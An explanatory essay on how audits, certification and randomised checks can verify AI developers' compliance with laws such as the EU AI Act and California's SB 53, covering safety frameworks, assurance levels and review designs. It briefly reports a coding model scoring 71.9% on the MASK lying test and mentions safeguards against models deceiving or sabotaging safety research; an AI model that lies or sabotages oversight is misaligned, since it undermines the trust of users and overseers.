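# Audits, certification and randomised testing as checks on AI developers' compliance with the law

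## What has to be checked, and what are audits, certificates and randomised tests?

Audits, certification and randomised testing are ways to find out whether a company obeys the law when outsiders cannot easily see for themselves. Financial accounts, medicines and food all go through such checks, and several governments now want them for companies that develop artificial intelligence. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. Randomised testing is a looser term for any check in which chance decides something, such as which company an inspector visits or which patients get a drug.

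Checking AI developers' compliance is hard partly because of how the laws are written. A general legal framework sets broad duties for a whole class of developers or systems and leaves the technical detail to standards or to the developers. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) describes the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, as the first attempt by any major economy to create such a framework for AI. California and New York have since put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

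Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain the difficulty with a driving example. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and enforcing it is mostly mechanical, whereas "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle that someone has to apply by judging each case. A duty to manage catastrophic risk adequately is like the second instruction, since it doesn't specify what to measure or set a threshold.

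Legislators have reasons to write this way. Nobody yet knows which safety practices work best, and a detailed rule may soon be out of date or encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mostly with principles, provided that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. They say this assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If a regulator cannot judge adequacy, the principle is close to unenforceable. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who doubts their assumptions may prefer more rules.

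### From a duty to a finding

To check a broad duty, someone has to turn it into something smaller. Suppose a law requires developers to manage catastrophic risk adequately, and the worry is that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer has a safety framework, which is a published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. An invented example of the steps:

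| Step | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The obligation in the statute | Manage catastrophic risk adequately |
| Standard | An account of what meeting the duty involves | The safety framework rules out releasing a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons |
| Criterion | A test with a pass mark | The safeguards must block at least 495 of 500 dangerous requests written by biologists |
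| Evidence | Records or measurements | Logs of all 500 requests, run on the version that customers use |
| Finding | A judgement with reasons | The safeguards blocked 471, so the developer did not meet the criterion |

The statute settles only the top row, not the figure of 495 or the choice of biologists. A developer could pass this test and still manage the risk badly, because the 500 requests missed the route a real attacker would take. It could also fail because the criterion was foolish. The finding is evidence about the duty, and the quality of that evidence depends on every choice made between the duty and the finding.

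Mökander and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the Commission's proposal, which required the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. No large dataset is completely free of errors. They worried that companies would treat a requirement they cannot put into practice as a box-ticking exercise, and that auditors would have no realistic benchmark. Kaminski (2026) describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding soft technical standards, and sees this as a threat to both its substance and its legitimacy. If that is right, whoever writes the standards decides much of what the law requires.

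Often the criterion does not exist yet. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that the tools for proving that AI systems meet the new legal requirements are still being researched and developed. American proposals have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a federal blueprint from OpenAI reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence, in which the most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state.

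A narrow duty is much easier to check. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit, which compares hiring rates across demographic groups. Nobody has a comparable measure for catastrophic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) strongly criticises most of the New York law, but counts the standardised test among its successes.

A duty can still be checked when there is no set criterion for meeting it. *Auditing large language models* (2023) separates compliance audits, which compare an organisation or system with predefined standards, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. It also argues that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about large language models, because the standards had yet to emerge and one model serves many different uses. A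 risk audit can proceed without a pass mark, but its finding rests on the auditor's judgement, which a developer can dispute.

### Who does the checking

People use this field's terms loosely. In *Assessing AI* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology complains that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) make a similar complaint about recent technology laws. They think the unclear terms do practical harm by scattering responsibility for auditing among many actors.

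The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give the most careful definitions, in *Conformity assessment* (2020). An audit means obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. Someone must define those requirements before the audit starts. Certification is a third party's statement that the requirements have been met, while a company's statement about itself is only a declaration. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent to do its work, and does not cover any particular product. A certificate gives assurance, but ISO/IEC note that it does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

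In EU product law, a conformity assessment is the procedure a company uses to show, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. A notified body is an organisation that a member state designates to carry out these assessments.

Checks also differ by who makes them. A first-party check is done by the developer itself. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest as a user, such as a bank that wants to buy access to a model. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user. Under these ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party, and a regulator acting for consumers can count as a second party.

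Others define these categories differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls an audit second-party when a company commissions it and a separate organisation conducts it, which would cover much of what the AI industry calls third-party auditing. More commonly, a third-party auditor is one outside both the company and its customers, even if the company pays for the audit. The ISO/IEC definition is based on control and does not mention payment. The third-party label therefore does not settle whether an auditor that depends on a developer's fees is free of that developer's control.

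*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company. The frontier audits it proposes would do both, with deep access to non-public information. Each audit would also carry one of four assurance levels, which show how much confidence its findings deserve given the access and methods used.

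The difference matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed developers' commitments and found that Anthropic had promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working within that limit could confirm that the company followed its own steps, but would not assess whether those steps reduced any risk.

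### The organisation, the model and the deployed system

*Auditing large language models* proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the organisation's division of responsibilities, its incentives and the records of how the model was developed. A model audit examines the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, for instance by measuring how it handles unexpected inputs. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether its intended function is legal and what effects it has over time.

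In the biological weapons example, the governance auditor would check whether anyone with the power to stop the release saw the test results. The model auditor would measure what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, and the application auditor would test whether the safeguards work in the product people use. A developer might do well on one of these and badly on another. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from one part. They add that a model can cause harm without being released, since developers also use their models internally, so checking only products will miss some of the risk.

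A check before release can prevent harm, but the checker has to guess how people will use the system. A check after release can draw on real use, and can be done once or continuously. Brundage and colleagues warn that a check's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Any law that relies on approval before release therefore needs a concept of substantial modification, meaning a change large enough to require a new assessment.

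Mökander and colleagues built their account of the AI Act on this division between before and after. Research on AI auditing already existed; *Auditing large language models* traces it to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues on how to audit algorithms. The 2021 paper's contribution was to apply the idea to a general legal framework. Mökander and colleagues defined auditing broadly, as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. Two mechanisms in the Commission's proposal for the Act met that definition. The first was the conformity assessment, which the provider of a high-risk system must complete before selling it. The second was post-market monitoring, in which the provider tracks the system's performance throughout its lifetime, reports serious incidents, and corrects or withdraws a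 system that no longer complies. Together, they argued, these amounted to a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system, although the proposal seldom used the word "audit".

The reading is useful, though its broad definition makes the law's checks look somewhat stronger than they are. As the authors pointed out, providers of most high-risk systems would carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so much of this auditing system consists of companies checking their own work. The authors mainly recommended strengthening the safeguards around those internal checks and translating vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The reading also fits some AI systems better than others. The 2021 proposal treated AI systems as products with an intended purpose, and Kaminski notes that the later provisions on general-purpose AI depart from the product-safety model. A model that millions of people use for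 unrelated tasks has no single purpose to assess it against.

### Three uses of chance

"Randomised" can refer to random inspections, in which the regulator draws lots to choose the target, time or sample so that nobody can predict it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) suggests a version for New York's bias audits, where auditors depend on data supplied by the audited company. Regulators would pick a small percentage of audited systems and re-examine them in full, running each system alongside its developers and auditors to verify the data. A repeat measurement by a second party to test whether the first auditor reported truthfully is called a back-check. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator audit large data centres, randomly or routinely, to catch developers training models that they had not reported.

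A randomised controlled trial, by contrast, assigns people or cases by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and then compares the outcomes. The most familiar trials test medicines, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* presents the clinical trials that American drug companies must run as a safeguard with no equivalent in AI. A trial of a hiring tool might randomly send half of the applications to recruiters who use the tool and half to recruiters who do not. The results would show how the tool affects applicants, but not whether the developer kept proper records or followed its safety framework.

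Regulators can also use randomisation to test whether an enforcement policy, such as auditing, improves compliance. The regulator randomly assigns companies or people to different treatments, such as an audit or no audit, and compares how well they comply afterwards. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for third-party audits of AI, cites a well-known tax audit experiment in Denmark that Kleven and colleagues published in 2011.

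These uses are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not carry over to another. Drug trials, for example, show that random assignment is good at isolating the effect of a treatment, which has no bearing on whether random inspections of AI companies deter cheating. Random inspections and enforcement experiments overlap in practice, because both may begin by drawing companies from a list. But an experiment also needs comparable data on the companies that were not drawn, and a regulator that only wants to catch offenders has little reason to collect them.

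### What else a government could do

Government inspectors could do the work instead, but they need legal powers and technical skill. *Regulatory Enforcement*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who judged in 2023 that many agencies lacked both, including the authority to subpoena code and models and the ability to audit them. Private auditors are partly a way around that shortage, although the government still needs enough expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one.

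Licensing goes further and forbids a developer to proceed without permission. *Certified Safe* sets out a licensing scheme for frontier AI. Schuett and colleagues list two other measures that apply before harm occurs: compulsory insurance and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). After harm occurs, a government can fine a developer or take its system off the market, and injured people can sue. Liability requires no inspection until something goes wrong, which is an attraction in general but a major weakness for catastrophic risks.

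Current proposals in the United States mix these checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes calls for independent audits of particular uses, independent verification organisations that would certify models against specific claims or requirements, government approval of systems before release, and outside assessors embedded within the companies. Most of these proposals depend on audits or something very similar, because a licensing authority or an insurer needs someone to establish the facts first.

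Whistleblowers are the partial exception, because an employee may know about a test result that was left out of the documents given to the auditor. The auditor cannot find that result by studying the documents more carefully. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) describes a looser arrangement in which the regulator investigates only after somebody inside the company raises a concern. This is cheap, but it fails if nobody speaks up.

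## How does an audit show whether an AI developer has complied?

A compliance audit compares what a developer did with what it had to do. In California, developers partly write their own obligations, because the state law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A company that breaks a promise in its framework may therefore be breaking the law.

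A hypothetical AI developer has made a common kind of promise: "Before each release, we will test the model for dangerous capabilities, and our safety committee will review the results." It released four models last year, and an auditor has to find out whether it kept the promise each time.

### Agreeing on criteria and scope

The auditor and the developer start by agreeing on what the promise means. "Release" could include a preview for ten business customers, or a model that only the developer's own staff use. If the developer gave a model a web browser after testing it, the promise might require another test. They should settle these questions before anyone looks at the evidence, because afterwards both sides will know which reading suits them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing pre-registration from science, where researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for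 success before they see any results.

Unclear criteria can lead to disputes over compliance, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". An auditor could use system logs to check which safeguards were running, but not to settle what the framework required. Emails from before the release might at least show how OpenAI's staff interpreted the wording.

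Even OpenAI's reading left open the factual question of whether the model had this long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that it did not, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran the tests and still be unable to say whether the conclusion was right.

A numerical pass mark doesn't prevent such disputes either if the developer leaves room to argue about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week later, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

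The auditor and developer also have to agree on the scope of the audit, which is the set of models, months and departments the auditor will examine. If the scope is narrow, a finding can be accurate but nearly useless. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo Research, an evaluation group OpenAI invited to assess its models, has complained that the company reduced the scope to part of one model's training. Faisal also reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as problems emerge.

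*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to turn a framework into criteria a reviewer can grade. The cheapest is to grade each promise as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can follow this easily, but vague promises leave the grade open to interpretation.

Alternatively, the company can turn each promise into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In one example, the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release, and the controls include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. Banks and technology companies already work this way. The drawback is that somebody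 has to choose the controls, and a company could have all of them in place while the safety case was wrong.

The remaining option is to grade the maturity of a process on a five-level scale. For a promise to forecast dangerous capabilities, level one means little or no forecasting, while level three means staff forecast consistently and managers use the results. Homewood and colleagues think this grading probably goes beyond a compliance review, because complying only requires reaching one particular level.

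### Getting access and collecting evidence

Developers have good reason to be careful about access, because an auditor may see security weaknesses, trade secrets or the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it). Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and the company can log every file they open.

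Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence usually qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which is milder than concluding that the company broke the rules. The harsher conclusion would give developers a stronger reason to cooperate, but auditors would need a fair way to decide which refusals are justified.

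Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence itself into four types:

- Structural evidence covers how the company says it governs itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural evidence covers how it puts its policies into effect, such as internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational evidence covers what people actually do, which a reviewer can learn from interviews or by following a task from start to finish.
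- Technical evidence comes from the models and computer systems, and includes test results and system logs.

The invented promise contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| What has to be true | Evidence that it was true | Evidence that it was not | Evidence that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests came before the release | Time-stamped logs of the complete tests | Logs that begin after customers had access | A summary of results with no date and no logs |
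| The developer tested the model it released | Matching digital fingerprints for the tested and released files | Records of further training after the tests | A manager's statement that the two versions were much the same |
| The committee reviewed the results | Minutes from before the release, with the results attached, and members who remember the discussion | An approval email that predates the results | A signed form that doesn't mention what the members read |

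A single untested release shows that the developer broke a promise to test "each release". To show that the developer kept the promise, the auditor needs good evidence that all four models were tested, or evidence for a sample when a developer has too many releases to check. The auditor also has to confirm that there were only four, which is hard if the agreed meaning of "release" includes internal use.

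Interviews can help the auditor decide where to look. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because their pay depends on the company doing well. An engineer who says the committee "always signs off anyway" has given the auditor a good reason to request the minutes, but hasn't proved anything about a particular release.

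A more recent dispute shows how much judging compliance depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under the California law. It describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers for either model. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

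OpenAI's staff may have assigned the missing tiers internally without publishing them. According to its framework, OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable, so an auditor could request that document for each release. If OpenAI had no such document for GPT-6 Astra, it would have broken that commitment. If the document existed and included the tiers, the question would be whether OpenAI also had to publish them. OpenAI might not have had to assign tiers in every case, since it wrote that it estimates risks with them "where appropriate and practicable". An auditor would have to decide which omissions that phrase allows.

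### Judging a deviation and giving an opinion

Suppose the auditor in the invented example finds that three releases were in order. For the fourth, the developer ran the tests on time, but the committee met the morning after the release. That breaks the promise, and the auditor has to judge how seriously. Financial auditors ask whether an error is material, meaning that it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An AI auditor could ask whether the late meeting left anyone exposed to a risk that the committee would have caught, whether managers knew about the delay, and whether it had happened before. The delay would be a minor failure if the test results were harmless, but very serious if they showed that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

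There is no agreed scale for this yet. With money, an auditor can at least compare an error with the company's profits.

The more work an auditor does, the more firmly they can state their conclusion. Auditors in other industries distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and reads documents, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest that the developer broke its promise. For reasonable assurance, which still falls short of certainty, the auditor does enough testing to state that the developer kept its promise in all material respects.

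Readers can easily mistake the negative wording for a finding that the developer complied. An auditor who had read only the committee's signed forms could truthfully report that nothing came to light, even if the developer had tested the wrong version of every model.

The auditor shows the company a draft of the report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and supply missing context, and would record its objections where appropriate, but would not let it control the conclusions. The report should state the scope of the audit and anything left out, the level of assurance, and the conclusions, with the reasoning behind them and any reservations. In the example, the auditor could fairly conclude that the developer kept its promise for three releases and broke it for one, and would explain how much the breach mattered.

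Afterwards, someone has to check that the company fixed the problem. The developer might promise to block future releases until the committee records its decision, and the auditor could return after the next release to see whether the block works. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could commit in advance to delaying certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies again. They also allow for the company choosing which of the reviewer's findings it accepts before it decides where it has failed to comply. That may be realistic for a voluntary review, but it would badly weaken a legal one.

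### Compliance is not adequacy

Everything so far concerns procedural compliance, meaning whether the company followed its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk.

A developer can fully keep a promise that is weak, or break a good one without causing harm, for instance by skipping its own tests because government scientists had just run much better ones.

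Whether a compliance auditor also has to judge quality depends on how the developer words its commitments. OpenAI writes in its 2026 framework that its risk assessments include "state-of-the-art evaluations". To check this, an auditor has to judge how good the evaluations are. A company that wants to avoid such judgements can promise only that it will run tests, which is easier to check but much less useful.

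Few developers have promised a full audit of either kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, two of which concerned audits:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with its framework |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | Third-party reviews about once a year, limited to procedure |
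| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of compliance with its framework |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems, and red-teaming with external parties |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | Internal audit under its general governance rules |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
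| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA also scored zero for internal audit. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they had committed to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

These scores measure what companies committed to in writing, not what they did or how well. A company with a low score may run good audits that it never promised, and G42's 90% does not show that any audit took place. The scores do show that most of these companies made few commitments an outsider could hold them to. The study also found that some companies weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the change, so an auditor must check which version was in force on the day of a release.

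OpenAI's newer framework came out too late to be included in these scores. It gives an auditor more to check, since it describes the tiers, requires tests before deployment and mentions written justifications. But OpenAI has kept its older Preparedness Framework and used it in its published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project points out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. An auditor checking compliance in California would have to rely mainly on the newer document, though much of the published evidence follows the older one.

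### Three ways to design a review

Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three packages for companies that want a voluntary review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four types |
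| Criteria | The framework as written | A small set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Public disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| After a breach | No delay to any action | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

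One recommendation is to combine reviewers, because no single reviewer has all the necessary skills. The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI well but have little experience with compliance reviews. Joint reviews cost more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

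The minimalist package would be a poor check on the hypothetical promise. Board minutes might show that the committee met, but the reviewer would see no test logs and could not tell whether the developer had tested the right model. Homewood and colleagues say that structural evidence gives only limited assurance of actual compliance. They still consider the minimalist and more ambitious packages feasible for leading companies doing their first review. The minimalist one might be useful practice, but if the company announces only that a review took place, the public may think the review established far more than it did.

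When reviews are yearly, staff know when the reviewer is coming and may behave better around that time. Reviews could instead follow major incidents or precede releases, when good behaviour is most valuable. Companies are likely to resist pre-release reviews because they can delay the release.

### How much confidence does a finding deserve?

Brundage and colleagues grade the strength of an audit with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels bring more access and time, and require the auditor to take less on trust:

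| Level | Access and scope | What it can support | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with access to several versions, some internal information and key staff | No glaring problems in the system examined | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months on one or more systems and company practices, with deeper model access, internal records and interviews across several teams | The developer followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
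| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The developer complied, even if it had strong reasons to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

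They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost figures are loose estimates.

The recommended minimum, AAL-1, isn't enough for the invented promise, because an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says and might accept its assurance that it tested the right version. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the tests and compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, which is almost exactly what this promise calls for. At AAL-3 the auditor would watch the decision as it happened. AAL-4 would be necessary only for someone who suspected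 the developer of forging its logs or hiding a model.

The levels measure confidence in a finding, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, or that the company has kept a weak commitment.

### Can anyone audit without agreed criteria?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that AI auditing is ready for the law to rely on it heavily. Audits get much of their legitimacy from uniform standards. In American financial accounting, one set of standards governs how companies report their finances, including when they count revenue, and another governs how auditors check those reports. AI has no settled equivalent of either. Two auditors could interpret a ban on discrimination by AI systems very differently, and a rule that names a single measure of fairness could miss other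 kinds of bias.

New York City twice delayed enforcing its law on automated hiring tools because so many people had comments and questions about the audit requirements, and disagreements continued even after the final rule. Standards can also take a very long time to develop. American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard for fingerprint ridges followed in 1986. Full ten-finger collection at visa offices and airports did not begin until 2008. Unlike fingerprints, AI changes quickly, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology expects it to take several years to develop the evaluation methods and metrics for frontier audits and to certify assessors.

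One could reply that criteria develop through practice. Guha and colleagues' own history of accounting partly supports this. Financial audits date back to the mid-nineteenth century, but the United States did not standardise its accounting until the twentieth. Companies kept hiring auditors in the meantime, which suggests that the audits were useful. New York's delays can also support the reply, since the city had to define its measures after passing a law that required them.

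But American accounting standards developed in response to the 1929 stock market crash and pressure from regulators, not through practice alone. If the AI equivalent of that crash is a catastrophe, waiting for it to set standards would defeat the purpose of the audits.

The objection applies most strongly to judgements of adequacy, which are mostly expert opinion. It applies much less to a check on whether tests took place before a release, because the developer has already set the criterion. Guha and colleagues mention this option themselves. SOC 2, a certification scheme in cybersecurity, checks whether a company has rigorous internal controls and follows them, without imposing specific technical standards. OpenAI already uses SOC 2 evaluations for its security programme. However, this approach gives companies a reason to write controls they can easily meet.

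California has taken a similar approach. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes a law that lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. To put the law into practice, the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. More detail would help auditors a lot, but it would again raise the concern that rules go out of date.

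Auditors would sometimes disagree even if they had agreed criteria. In a study that Guha and colleagues refer to, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. The inspectors were working from a health code, which AI auditors do not have. Training and peer review made the inspectors more accurate and consistent. AI auditors could learn from each other in the same way, but only if they can see how others reached their findings. If a company announces only that a review took place, other auditors cannot use that review to develop shared criteria.

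The reply may soon be tested in practice. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX set dates for control standards in the following January, so the companies are due to hire their auditors before those standards are due.

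## How does certification work, and what does a certificate prove?

An audit report can run to dozens of pages, and most people who buy an AI system will never read one. A certificate reduces the report's finding to a pass. This makes it easy to use but easy to misread, because the pass applies only to the standard, the product or department, and the dates named on the certificate.

### Standards, certifiers and accreditors

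Certification has three layers. A standards body writes the requirements. A certifier, usually a private company paid by its clients, checks whether those clients meet them. An accreditor supervises the certifier by reviewing its procedures, checking its auditors' qualifications and watching some of those auditors at work. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation of a certifier that does poor work. Most European countries have one national accreditor. Accreditors are accountable mainly to each other, through assessments under international agreements.

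Certifiers and accreditors have their own standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry for a European report on AI conformity assessment, lists the main ones: ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditors.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and has a certificate from an accredited certifier. The accreditor has probably never seen the software. It has looked at how the certifier works, and perhaps at a sample of the certifier's files. If the standard doesn't mention discrimination, the company, the certifier and the accreditor can all do their jobs properly while the software marks down every applicant over fifty.

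What a certificate proves also depends on what the certifier examined. For a product certificate, the certifier tests the product, or a sample of it, against technical requirements. For a management-system certificate, it checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. A product certifier for kettles, for example, would boil water in one and check whether the handle gets too hot, while a management-system certifier would ask who at the factory tests the handles, how often, and what happens when one fails. Good procedures make good kettles more likely, but a factory can follow its procedures and still produce a bad one.

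The gap is wider for AI. Engineers know what handle temperature is safe, but there is no agreed figure for how often CV-screening software may misjudge an applicant. Procedures are much easier to standardise than results, so most AI certificates so far cover procedures.

### The EU's route for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they are sold. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they are medical devices or other products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or are safety components of such products.

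Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so once the rules apply, the CV company will have to go through these steps:

1. It builds the software to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. It sets up a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities that are supposed to keep its products compliant.
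3. It assesses itself, under a procedure called internal control. Its staff check the quality management system against the Act, check from the technical documentation that the software meets the requirements, and confirm that they developed the software as the documentation describes.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the same two letters that appear on toys and phone chargers.
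5. It registers the software in an EU database.
6. It monitors the software after sale and reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

No outsider has to check the software before it goes on sale. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this is a declaration by the CV company about itself, not a certification. The CE mark appears either way, but when a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A buyer who doesn't know this can't tell from the mark whether a notified body was involved.

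Companies will have a lot of freedom over the last step. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

The requirements in the first step are broad, so companies can use standards to show that they meet them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the law automatically deems manufacturers who rely on such a standard to be compliant, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. An authority can still try to show that a product breaks the law, but the company no longer has to defend its own reading of a vague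 requirement.

According to the European Commission's request for the AI standards, a system that follows a standard is presumed to meet only the requirements that the standard covers. If the CV company follows a standard on logging, it still has to find its own way of showing that its training data are good enough.

### Which systems need a notified body?

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In seven of them, providers assess their own systems. The Omnibus confirms that notified bodies currently have a role only in biometrics. Self-assessment is therefore the normal route for systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, though this count of areas doesn't show how many products fall into each.

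| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has followed harmonised standards or official substitutes covering all the requirements |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |

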